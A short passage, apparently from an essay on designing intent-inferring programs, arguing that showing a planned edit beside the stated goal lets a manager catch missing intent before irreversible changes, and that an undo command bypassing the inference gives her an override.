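Showing the planned change beside the goal would close part of the gap. "Shorten the report: delete page two, keep last month's figures" gives the manager two things to object to, and the second reveals the missing intent even if she agrees with the first. This only works if she reads the message before the program acts, so it suits changes that are hard to reverse, such as overwriting her numbers. For other changes, an undo command that bypasses the inference gives her the kind of override that Carey recommends.
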